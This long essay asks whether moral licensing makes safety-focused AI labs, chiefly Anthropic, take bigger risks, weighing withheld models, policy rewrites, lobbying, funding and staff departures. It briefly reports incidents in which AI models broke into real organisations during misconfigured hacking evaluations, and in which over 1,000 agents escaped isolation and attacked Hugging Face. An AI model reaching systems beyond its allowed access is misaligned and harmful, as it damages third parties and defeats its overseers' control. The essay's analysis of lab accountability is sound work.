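Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Either investors thought six weeks would cost the company little, or they valued its reputation for caution. So the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping threatened its business.

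Anthropic can still use a new frontier model for safety, security and alignment work during its new 14-day waiting period. Amodei calls the period an experiment and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking. The line between safety research and other work is blurry, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for research.

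These decisions show that a company can slow down for weeks without waiting for its rivals, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a year, when a competitor might take its place.

### Saunders's principles

Saunders designed his principles for people who might be biased, misinformed or influenced by those around them, and he wanted the rules to limit the damage if their case for racing was wrong. His main advice for a race is to write down in advance what would end it. He suggests that a lab could then stop making its models more intelligent and work on products and on making its existing models more reliable. He doesn't expect it to close. Carlsmith similarly suggests that Anthropic might one day leave the race to work on advocacy or published alignment research.

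One of Saunders's exit conditions is a lead big enough that going faster is unnecessary, which resembles the lead condition in Anthropic's policy. But he also wants labs to investigate whether the race is really close. A competitor may be right behind only because it copies the leader, and might not overtake if the leader slowed down. In a race with China, he wants evidence about actual data centres, not guesses about what China could build. He asks labs to try alternatives such as diplomacy even if they expect to fail, because nobody can reach an agreement without trying.

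Two more principles cover any decision that could lead to disaster. The decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and should at least include people who don't stand to gain money or power. They also shouldn't impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence, checked by independent reviewers, that the benefits outweigh it.

Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a lab might offer that its system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. The best realistic option is an argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, backed by tests. He considers it unacceptable to find a dangerous behaviour and patch it without understanding the cause, since the system may have many similar problems. He ranks "vibes" last, meaning that people have used the system a little and think it's probably fine.

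His remaining principles are that people shouldn't give power to anyone they can't hold accountable, and that they should notice when they can no longer follow their own rules. Warning signs include having information withheld from them and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks leaving is usually the safest response, and he resigned from OpenAI after his proposals seemed to make no progress.

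The most controversial detail is how far the benefits should outweigh the downsides. Saunders suggested that benefits 1.1 times as large wouldn't be enough, but that benefits ten times as large might be, if the people making the estimate were confident that it wasn't wrong by a factor of ten.

Requiring the benefits to be at least ten times the added risk would rule out many labs that a simple calculation favours. In the invented example from earlier, joining the race brought 2.75 percentage points of safety benefits and added 2 points of risk, a ratio of about 1.4. With the same benefits, the lab could add no more than 0.275 points of risk and still pass the tenfold test. One critic objected that this margin would cripple careful actors, because most honest developers who followed it would never do anything that could cause large harms, while less careful developers would carry on. The critic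 also accepted that a rule could be crippling and still be right.

Saunders later withdrew the tenfold figure as a rule for risks of human extinction. He suggested instead that people should be about 95% sure that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for their own bias, and that they should distrust any case where the good and harm nearly balance. Under this standard, a lab could act on a modest but well-established benefit. The lab in the example would still struggle to meet it, since its estimates of how much it speeds up the race and how much its rivals copy it are little more than guesses.

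Another commenter proposed dropping the number and asking instead how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied their views were, and whether they agreed that it was good for humanity. A lab would find it harder to satisfy such a group than to persuade itself, particularly if the group could see the safety case and publish its objections before training began.

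## Have safety-branded labs taken bigger risks?

Moral licensing predicts that a lab will take bigger risks than it would if its staff didn't think of themselves as the careful ones, but not necessarily bigger risks than its rivals take. Most of the relevant decisions on record are Anthropic's, because it has staked more of its reputation on caution than other large labs have.

### Withholding the first Claude

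Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people when it held back the first Claude in 2022, and Amodei knew that a release could make the company rich and famous. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

The decision also won Anthropic trust. Many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and they found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. That reputation mostly lasted while the company raised more than $7 billion. The trust partly offset the sacrifice, since it is valuable to a company that recruits people on the strength of its principles. Amodei can hardly have counted on that in 2022, and he told TIME that the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

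Given what he knew at the time, he chose the smaller risk. A rumour about the unreleased chatbot may have led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner, but he had little reason to expect that.

### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 put Anthropic at the front of the market and angered people who believed Amodei had told them this wouldn't happen.

One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early investor, reportedly had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, understood more specifically that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. The first two public versions of Claude fitted that description,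 and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Some Anthropic employees later said that this had never been an explicit commitment and described the company's priorities from a couple of years earlier. The published record supports them. In its 2023 essay on its views, Anthropic said only that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which rules out very little.

Three people came away with the same impression, so one careless listener can't explain it. But they were recalling private conversations, and describing a plan in 2022 isn't the same as promising never to change it. The strongest complaint is that Anthropic changed its practice without telling the people who had relied on the old one. That matters even if nobody meant to mislead them, because some had given the company money.

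In October 2026, Amodei defended pushing the frontier on the grounds that a careful company has more influence there, which he called "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". If he's right, the second-best policy was a mistake. That would justify the release, but not Anthropic's failure to tell investors that the policy had changed.

### Money from the Gulf

In a 2025 memo, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected people to call this hypocritical. He had written in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states couldn't overpower them.

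Amodei admitted that the hope of further investment could give the investors "some soft power" over the company. He worried that Anthropic might have to make concessions to raise the largest possible sums. His solution was to see how much it could raise without concessions, which he thought was probably still many billions, "and then hold firm if they ask".

This openly acknowledges the risk but postpones the safeguard until the company depends more on the money. Critics doubt that Anthropic would keep to its safeguards then. They cite its lobbying on a California bill, in which it opposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify certain customers. The rule hardly affected Anthropic, but it did affect Amazon, one of its main investors. Amazon's interests may have influenced Anthropic's position, though Anthropic could have had its own reasons to oppose the rule.

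The Gulf decision is also hard to reconcile with the good-actor argument. Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states might get powerful AI first, yet he proposed to keep his company in the race with money from two of them. The two positions are consistent if the investors get only a financial return, but he conceded that they might get more.

### Four months without Mythos

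Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from the public between February and June 2026 because they were good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the safeguards against misuse weren't ready. Until then, only a small group of cyberdefence partners could use them. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz treated Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a Mythos-class model made public with strong safeguards.

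Amodei thinks the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before such tools became common. The later spread of those abilities supports him. Constantin notes in *I take responsibility* (2026) that by October Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic couldn't have stopped these abilities from spreading permanently, so a few months to prepare was about the most a delay could give companies.

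Of the decisions here, this one has the clearest link between what the company gave up and the harm it wanted to prevent. Keeping a model from customers protects the public from hackers who would otherwise use it through a subscription, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally to build the next one.

### Breaking into real organisations

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). One of the three models involved, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

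Anthropic took a risk by testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that could reach the real internet if someone made a mistake, though nobody there decided to attack these organisations. Such tests are useful because a lab can't design safeguards for its models without knowing what they can do. But better isolation would have preserved most of that benefit, so it's hard to defend the risk as necessary for the research.

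Anthropic's explanation of the incidents caused a separate dispute. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later walked back. A configuration error explains how a model came to reach a real company, but not whether the model thought the company was part of the exercise or would have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic gave Congress the answer to that question that was most favorable to itself.

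### The leaked bill

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the letter in a much broader complaint in October 2026, during a fight over legislation. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

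The damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's AI laws. Safety advocates objected more to the draft's other provisions. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and concluded that Anthropic's draft made dangerous models harder to block. The draft also set no standards for the evaluators who would check the labs. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

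Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft covered only part of what the company wanted. Some ideas, he said, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. He promised clearer wording on the powers states would keep, including rules on whether a lab can shut down its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what it contains. He was alarmed that Anthropic had opened negotiations with terms he would reject even as a compromise. Elsewhere, he granted that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects.

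### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Calvin thought Cimino's reply avoided the main issue. On 19 October he asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done. Amodei answered two days later. Mowshowitz reproduces both lists and summarises Amodei's response to Calvin's items.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei responded |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call to slow the industry |
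| The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a weaker companion framework with no binding rules on using models internally | Changes the company needed for flexibility |
| The letter to Congress; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | "Could have been handled better", and he took responsibility |

The response to the first group explains when those activities began, but not why they should continue. Amodei wants the industry to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share of research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is the acceleration that alarms him, so an earlier starting date is a weak defence of it. A better defence is that Anthropic would achieve little by slowing down alone, but that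 relies on the good-actor argument again.

The three items in the last group are all things Anthropic told Congress or the public. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as thinking that some errors are acceptable, because a company that never made any would be too cautious. That is reasonable for most business decisions, but it's less comforting for statements like these, since outsiders depend on them to know what is happening inside the company.

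Before he turned to Calvin's items, Amodei listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the past year at commercial cost. Two of these, the Mythos delay and the filters against biological weapons, restricted its models. The filters are so strict that they block many harmless requests and biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own laxer rules. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even through third countries, and Amodei believes it is the only frontier lab with this policy.

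Several more items were political. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. In June 2026 Amodei argued publicly that the government should be able to block model releases. He has backed limits on chip exports to China despite business partners' objections, and he says his clash with the Department of War in February could have seriously damaged the company. The remaining items are detailed public reports about AI's dangers and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

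These examples give details that Anthropic had earlier left out. In September its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had slowed down several times, but NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) pointed out that he didn't say what it had slowed, when, or for how long.

### What the two lists can settle

Amodei concluded that his list "far outweigh[s]" Calvin's, which treats the dispute as a matter of weighing good deeds against bad ones. Moral credits would work the same way, although a person can make such a list without having licensed himself to do anything.

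Calvin asked what the company was like and gave nine bad examples, which made a list of good examples in reply almost inevitable. A question about a single item would have been harder to deflect. If Calvin had asked only why the draft bill barred other agencies from suspending a dangerous model, citing strict biology filters would not have answered the question.

It's also unclear what the two lists are supposed to measure. Amodei chose his examples because they lost Anthropic money or political support and, he says, made AI safer. But how much a company gives up doesn't show how much risk it removes. Refusing a large Chinese customer might cost a lot of money but prevent little harm, and a cheap change to a testing environment might have prevented the breaches.

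The dangers differ too. Biology filters make it harder for a terrorist to get help from Claude, but they don't reduce the risk that a future model escapes human control. If spending on faster AI research increases that risk, the filters could offset the increase only in an estimate of total risk, which neither man offered.

Some of the entries overlap. Amodei took credit for helping to pass state laws and for saying that the government should be able to block models. Calvin's ninth item was a bill that would override parts of state law and make blocking difficult. A strong enough federal law might still be worth the trade, as Cimino argued. But until someone writes that law, Anthropic can't claim full credit for both.

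According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin also offered a comparison that avoids the arithmetic, suggesting that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have treated them as proof of greed and recklessness. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to describe the decisions to people without naming the company and see whether their judgments change when they learn the name. A change wouldn't necessarily show bias, since a company's record is some evidence about its intentions. It would be harder to justify for something like the draft bill, whose effects don't depend on who wrote it.

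### Assurances that didn't last

Other critics argue at greater length that Anthropic keeps its promises until they become inconvenient and then quietly drops them. They rely mostly on events before 2026.

The easiest evidence to check is in the successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training. Later versions omitted this commitment, and critics found no mention of the removal in the list of changes. The 2023 version also promised to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic removed that promise in October 2024 but acknowledged this only in a later update, which misidentified the version that had removed it.

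In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that needed its third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed that level's requirements. They no longer covered theft of the model's weights by employees with access to the systems that process them. By 2026, Mowshowitz was describing the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Amodei has described the record very differently. In early 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that there had been "a good history of us sticking to our commitments" and contrasted this with some other companies' behaviour, according to a transcript on The Singju Post.

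The critics' second example is that Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company, or even to reveal that they had agreed to this. It began removing the terms in 2024, after OpenAI's similar agreements had caused a scandal. A co-founder said that signatories were free to disclose the agreements and regretted that some had been unclear. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had been very explicit that he could not disclose it. Such secrecy matters more at a safety-branded lab than at most companies, because former staff are among the few people who can say whether the safety claims are true.

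The critics also accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation that it claimed to favour. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. Anthropic asked for changes, and by the critics' count it got five of them in full, three in part, and failed to get one. It still never formally supported the bill, which the governor vetoed. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as having backed the bill, which is understandable because the company's final letter was favourable. But the governor's staff rely on subject lines to sort such letters, and the subject line of Anthropic's letter didn't state support.

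Clark warned that large fines for technical violations under New York's RAISE Act could threaten smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for a model.

Critics also question what would change the leadership's mind. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if making AI safe might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence otherwise, and that it would sound the alarm if the evidence turned out badly. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. But a lack of evidence for the worst case doesn't meet the company's own rule, which required evidence against it.

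People who replied to these charges mostly disputed what the charges implied about character. One argued that outsiders underestimate how many things a lab's leaders handle at once, and how easily even trustworthy people fail at a few of them, but agreed that the AI safety community had too often trusted labs naively. Another objection was that the critics mixed what they could document with what they inferred, such as what Clark must have known when he wrote about small companies.

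That objection is fair. The charge that Anthropic dropped commitments without drawing attention to it is well supported, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. The charge that its leaders never meant to keep them rests on guesses about motive. Overwork could explain one missing entry in a list of changes, but it explains less well why all the unlisted changes critics found weakened commitments. However, critics looking for broken promises wouldn't have collected unlisted changes that strengthened them.

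### The founders before Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting the company, and some critics think that work did more to start the AI race than Anthropic could ever make up for.

According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei came to think that making language models larger might be the fastest path to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had just warned the public about the dangers of GPT-2, and larger models could make those dangers worse. Amodei still argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible, but not release the result immediately. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

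The idea of building quickly and releasing slowly is older than Anthropic, which applied it when it withheld Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026. The approach makes sense if most of the danger comes from what customers do with a model. It gives much less protection if the danger comes from the race itself, because competitors can respond to a demonstration or a rumour as well as to a product.

It is uncertain how much of the later race the founders caused. Altman agreed with Amodei's plan, and OpenAI's other leaders had their own reasons for supporting it, so the company might have built something like GPT-3 a little later without Amodei. The critics also give almost no weight to the founders' safety research, because they think controlling such systems is probably impossible. Given that belief, no amount of safety research could justify any acceleration, whatever the results. A reader who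 thinks control is achievable would have to weigh the research against the acceleration. The critics admit that they left out the founders' other positive contributions.

Anthropic's example may also affect people who never compete with it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried but complains that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The more seriously people take Anthropic's concern for safety, the more its decision to build AI looks like permission for others to do the same. Only a company with a good reputation can cause this harm, though nobody has measured it and many developers would need no permission.

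### How the other labs compare

None of this shows that Anthropic is more reckless than its competitors. Outside assessments mostly suggest the reverse.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published an expert panel's grades for AI companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people. Stelling and colleagues, who scored published safety frameworks the same year, also ranked Anthropic first.

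Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they favour labs that write long reports. They also predate the 2026 incidents, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them and some then attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic's models broke into at least three organisations. These incidents partly reflect luck and test design, so they don't clearly show which company took bigger risks, but both companies let models reach systems they should not have had access to.

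In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's technical staff understand the dangers much better than staff at other labs do, and that OpenAI has deeper cultural problems. He cites David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's culture inadequate. He has met people there who believe they will muddle through because they are more competent than "those other idiots". This is one well-informed observer's impression, but it is more recent than the ratings.

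Even the critics who accuse Anthropic of undermining SB 1047 say that other AI companies behaved much worse, and they attribute the difference to pressure from Anthropic's staff. If they're right, the company's safety image restrains its leaders to some extent, because employees who joined because of safety can hold them to it.

However, good practices don't guarantee a small total risk. A company with strong safeguards and the most capable model in the world may endanger more people than a careless company whose model can't do much. The ratings compare how well companies handle danger, so they are a poor measure of total risk. Calvin's first four items, on chips, computing deals and faster research, all concern how much danger a company creates.

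### Safer than rivals and riskier than necessary

A lab can be the most careful in its industry and still take risks that it wouldn't take with a humbler view of itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of its rivals' decisions carries a 15% chance of disaster and each of its own carries 10%. If its staff trusted themselves less, they would test for longer and wait for more outside review, and the risk would fall to 7%, so their confidence adds three percentage points.

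Comparing companies can reveal the gap between 10% and 15%, but not the 7%, because no one observes how the lab would otherwise have behaved. Defenders who cite Anthropic's high ratings and critics who cite its worst decisions can both be right, since they are often answering different questions.

The nearest available substitute is to compare Anthropic with its own past. In 2022 it kept a finished model private, partly because it feared setting off a race. In 2026 it held Mythos back until the safeguards were ready, then released it. On 9 November, two months after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, it launched new versions of Fable and Mythos. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertised them as up to 30% faster and cut the standard price by 20%. Ten days after the launch, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the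 company wouldn't give in to commercial pressure.

Exame points out that he had never proposed to stop all training, so the launches didn't break his word. But they suggest that Anthropic now accepts a level of competition it once tried to avoid. Anthropic could have changed because it grew more confident in its own carefulness, or because ChatGPT had already started the race and keeping a model private could no longer prevent it.

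## Is moral licensing the right explanation of what the labs do?

A company can call itself careful and then speed up for reasons other than moral licensing. Its leaders may be afraid of rivals, or they may have weighed the risks and honestly concluded that the world is safer if they go ahead. They may want to protect their shares or their standing among colleagues. The company may have hired mainly people who already agreed with its plan, or its leaders may talk about safety because it's good for business.

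All of these could be partly true of the same company, and even of the same person. But each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Moral licensing | The same person takes more risk after thinking about a good record, even if rivals, pay and evidence stay the same |
| Competitive pressure | Labs take more risk as rivals get closer, and less once rules bind everyone, whatever they think of themselves |
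| Sincere calculation | Decisions change in either direction when the estimates change, even if that costs the company money |
| Bias from equity and status | People who would lose more from a delay find the same evidence less alarming |
| Selection of staff | People accept the good-actor argument before they join, and leave if they stop accepting it |
| Commercial strategy | Safety measures follow the company's interests, and leaders worry less in private than in public |

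Labs' public decisions rarely show which of these explanations is right. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that competitors would carry on regardless. People under competitive pressure would say that, but so would people who had sincerely concluded that a pause would do harm, and people who wanted to protect a $380 billion company.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is a little more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, that the company will lose to its rivals without it, and that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Those claims fit competitive pressure and commercial strategy better than licensing. But lawyers and executives write a prospectus for investors, so it's a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders tell themselves.

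### What licensing itself predicts

Most licensing experiments measure behaviour within minutes of the good deed. If labs license themselves the same way, their riskier choices should come soon after decisions that won them praise.

It's easy to find apparent examples of moral licensing. In February 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Department of War over military uses of its models, which impressed at least one of its harsher critics, and it dropped its pause commitment the same month. But the clash is unlikely to have prompted that change, because rewriting such a policy probably takes more than a month.

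Counterexamples are just as easy to find. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on 19 November Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Eleven days later the company postponed its main training run, which looks more like consistency with that promise than moral licensing.

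Large labs make so many decisions that a risky one will sometimes come soon after a praised one by chance. If a lab makes one risky decision a month on average, at random times, about 37% of its praised decisions will come less than two weeks before a risky one. To show licensing, researchers would need a complete list of a lab's decisions, ratings from people who didn't know the order, and more of these pairs than chance would produce.

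If licensing explains what the labs do, a lab should also take more liberties in front of people who know and admire its record than in private. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* found licensing mainly in people who were being watched, a prediction the researchers had registered beforehand. Anthropic's leaked draft bill points the other way. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the company's public position, and Anthropic had kept it confidential, which suggests it wasn't relying on its admirers to excuse it. However, draft bills are often confidential, and the congressional staff who saw this one may have known Anthropic's reputation.

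If licensing works through credentials, we would expect people to cite their good character when they want to do something questionable. Anthropic's filing does something similar in describing the seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The filing also gives them 50.1% of the votes on certain matters. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run.

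This is an appeal to character, but founders of other technology companies have kept control in similar ways without claiming any special virtue. The appeal also concerns who makes the decisions and doesn't defend any particular risk. When Anthropic's leaders do defend one, they usually talk about competitors. Amodei's list of sacrifices comes closer to what licensing predicts, but he wrote it to answer an accusation.

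### Does giving up revenue count against licensing?

Good deeds that require a sacrifice seem to keep people behaving well, while easy ones are more likely to license worse behavior later. Anthropic's defenders can use this finding, because a lab that withholds a model for four months and turns away Chinese customers is giving up real money, and the research suggests that it would become more careful afterwards.

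This defence is reasonable, but the people who benefit from a good record may not be the ones who made the sacrifices behind it. If people can draw moral licence from their group, the effect should be stronger in recent recruits, who gave up little, than in the founders. Critics usually suspect the opposite, since they mostly worry about the leaders.

The cost must also be large relative to the lab's resources. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so a delay that could have ruined the company in 2022 might now be affordable. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

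One defender of doing safety research inside labs argues that researchers who make models more capable hate delays but care much less about losing 5% of their computing power. If that's right, a large safety budget is weak evidence of what a lab would sacrifice. The delays to Mythos and to the next training run are better evidence, because Anthropic gave up time.

Sacrifices like these are also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. They fit a sincere calculation well if the company would make them even when praise was unlikely.

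### Shares, status and colleagues

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company. Their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

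The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave them about $30 billion of those shares, or more than $4 billion each on average. The pledge removes most of their personal gain from a higher share price, but it also gives them a respectable reason to want one, because a more valuable company means more money for charity. Someone who thinks this way can argue for a release without feeling greedy.

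The pledge may even cause moral licensing in the people who made it, since some experiments suggest that merely planning a good deed can have this effect. In that case, financial bias and moral licensing would be very hard to tell apart.

The founders' voting power protects them from outside shareholders, but it doesn't remove their own financial interest or the company's need for revenue. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion, so it would be under commercial pressure even if its shareholders never complained.

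Joe Carlsmith faced a smaller version of the founders' conflict when he decided to accept his Anthropic shares for the time being. He hoped to donate some of the money, but he also wanted financial security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and money for his family and perhaps for children. He said openly that he was weighing his own interests as well as altruistic ones.

This doesn't sound much like licensing. Carlsmith didn't claim that years of work on AI risk had earned him the shares or would protect him from their influence. He treated the conflict of interest as real and planned to reconsider, so his account fits ordinary, openly admitted self-interest much better.

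He also noted that refusing the shares wouldn't make him impartial, because an employee can go easy on his employer to protect his salary. Paying safety staff less might make things worse by drawing good researchers into capabilities work. Paying them the same amount in cash would avoid that problem, but he wasn't sure which policy would be best overall.

The Anthropic employee who said his shares barely affected his judgment did think he was biased by the people around him, his stable and prestigious job, his fear of saying something wrong or hurting someone, and the appeal of being an insider. But people may not notice these pressures, so he could be wrong about which matters most. They may not notice licensing either, so interviews with staff can't settle whether it explains what the labs do.

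Social pressure should make people adopt the views of the people around them, whether or not they own shares. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Jacob Coxon recalls colleagues at Anthropic talking about "endgame" and "crunch time". If everyone in an office believes that the next year or two will decide humanity's fate, holding back can feel like desertion, even to someone with no record of good deeds.

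Money or friendship could influence even people who fear human extinction, perhaps because the risk from AI is so hard to measure that they will rarely know whether a particular decision matters to human survival. Under that much uncertainty, even honourable people can rationalise their choices. But moral credentials are also supposed to work best when an act is open to interpretation, so the uncertainty doesn't help decide between moral licensing and the influence of money or friendship.

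### Who joins, and who leaves

People who think nobody should build frontier models mostly don't apply to Anthropic, and staff who come to think so tend to leave. This selection alone can produce a workforce that finds the good-actor argument obvious, even if no one there has become less careful. Moral licensing, by contrast, requires a person to behave differently after a good deed.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is consistent with selection. A mathematician, he had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he says that people at Anthropic understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly" and conclude that they have to do it themselves.

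Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, although he still had equity in OpenAI. His departure fits financial bias, social pressure and selection about equally well, since a newcomer without vested shares may find it easier to leave than someone with five years of friendships at the company. It therefore doesn't show that shares biased the colleagues who stayed.

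Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had, but he saw both companies racing. This is one person's impression, but if a lab with a weaker sense of mission races just as hard, competition probably explains more of the racing than self-image does.

He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had just resigned in protest, so the fact that he hadn't seen such a compromise is some evidence against the claim that licensing had already made Anthropic careless. But he had spent only four months in one part of a large company and could have missed a lot.

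Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify continuing. This closely resembles Bandura's account of people excusing their conduct by comparing themselves with a dangerous adversary. People can have this bias about rivals without feeling virtuous.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

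If moral credentials were making Anthropic's work look safe to him, his estimate would probably be more comforting. His position fits a sincere judgment that he can reduce the danger from inside. It could also fit moral credits, which let people do things they still consider bad, or the relief some people may feel after warning others. His statement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

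### Self-interest without self-deception

Some critics don't think Anthropic's leaders are fooling themselves. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that the company's safety warnings serve its business. Anthropic refused to sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it cited the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons. It also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model using a competitor's. The magazine points out that such a crackdown would make it harder for rivals to catch up and could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

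Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category. A policy can help a company and also make the public safer, so Anthropic's benefit doesn't show why it holds the position. Cases where safety and profit conflict are better evidence of its motives.

Coxon reports that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and admit their fear to colleagues. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. These accounts suggest that the company strategically adjusts its message to its audience. But they're hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders invented the danger to impress investors, since those leaders should then be less worried in private.

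The prospectus discusses the danger at length. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX. But companies have to disclose risks to investors, and thorough disclosure can protect them from lawsuits, so the page count is weak evidence of how worried anyone is.

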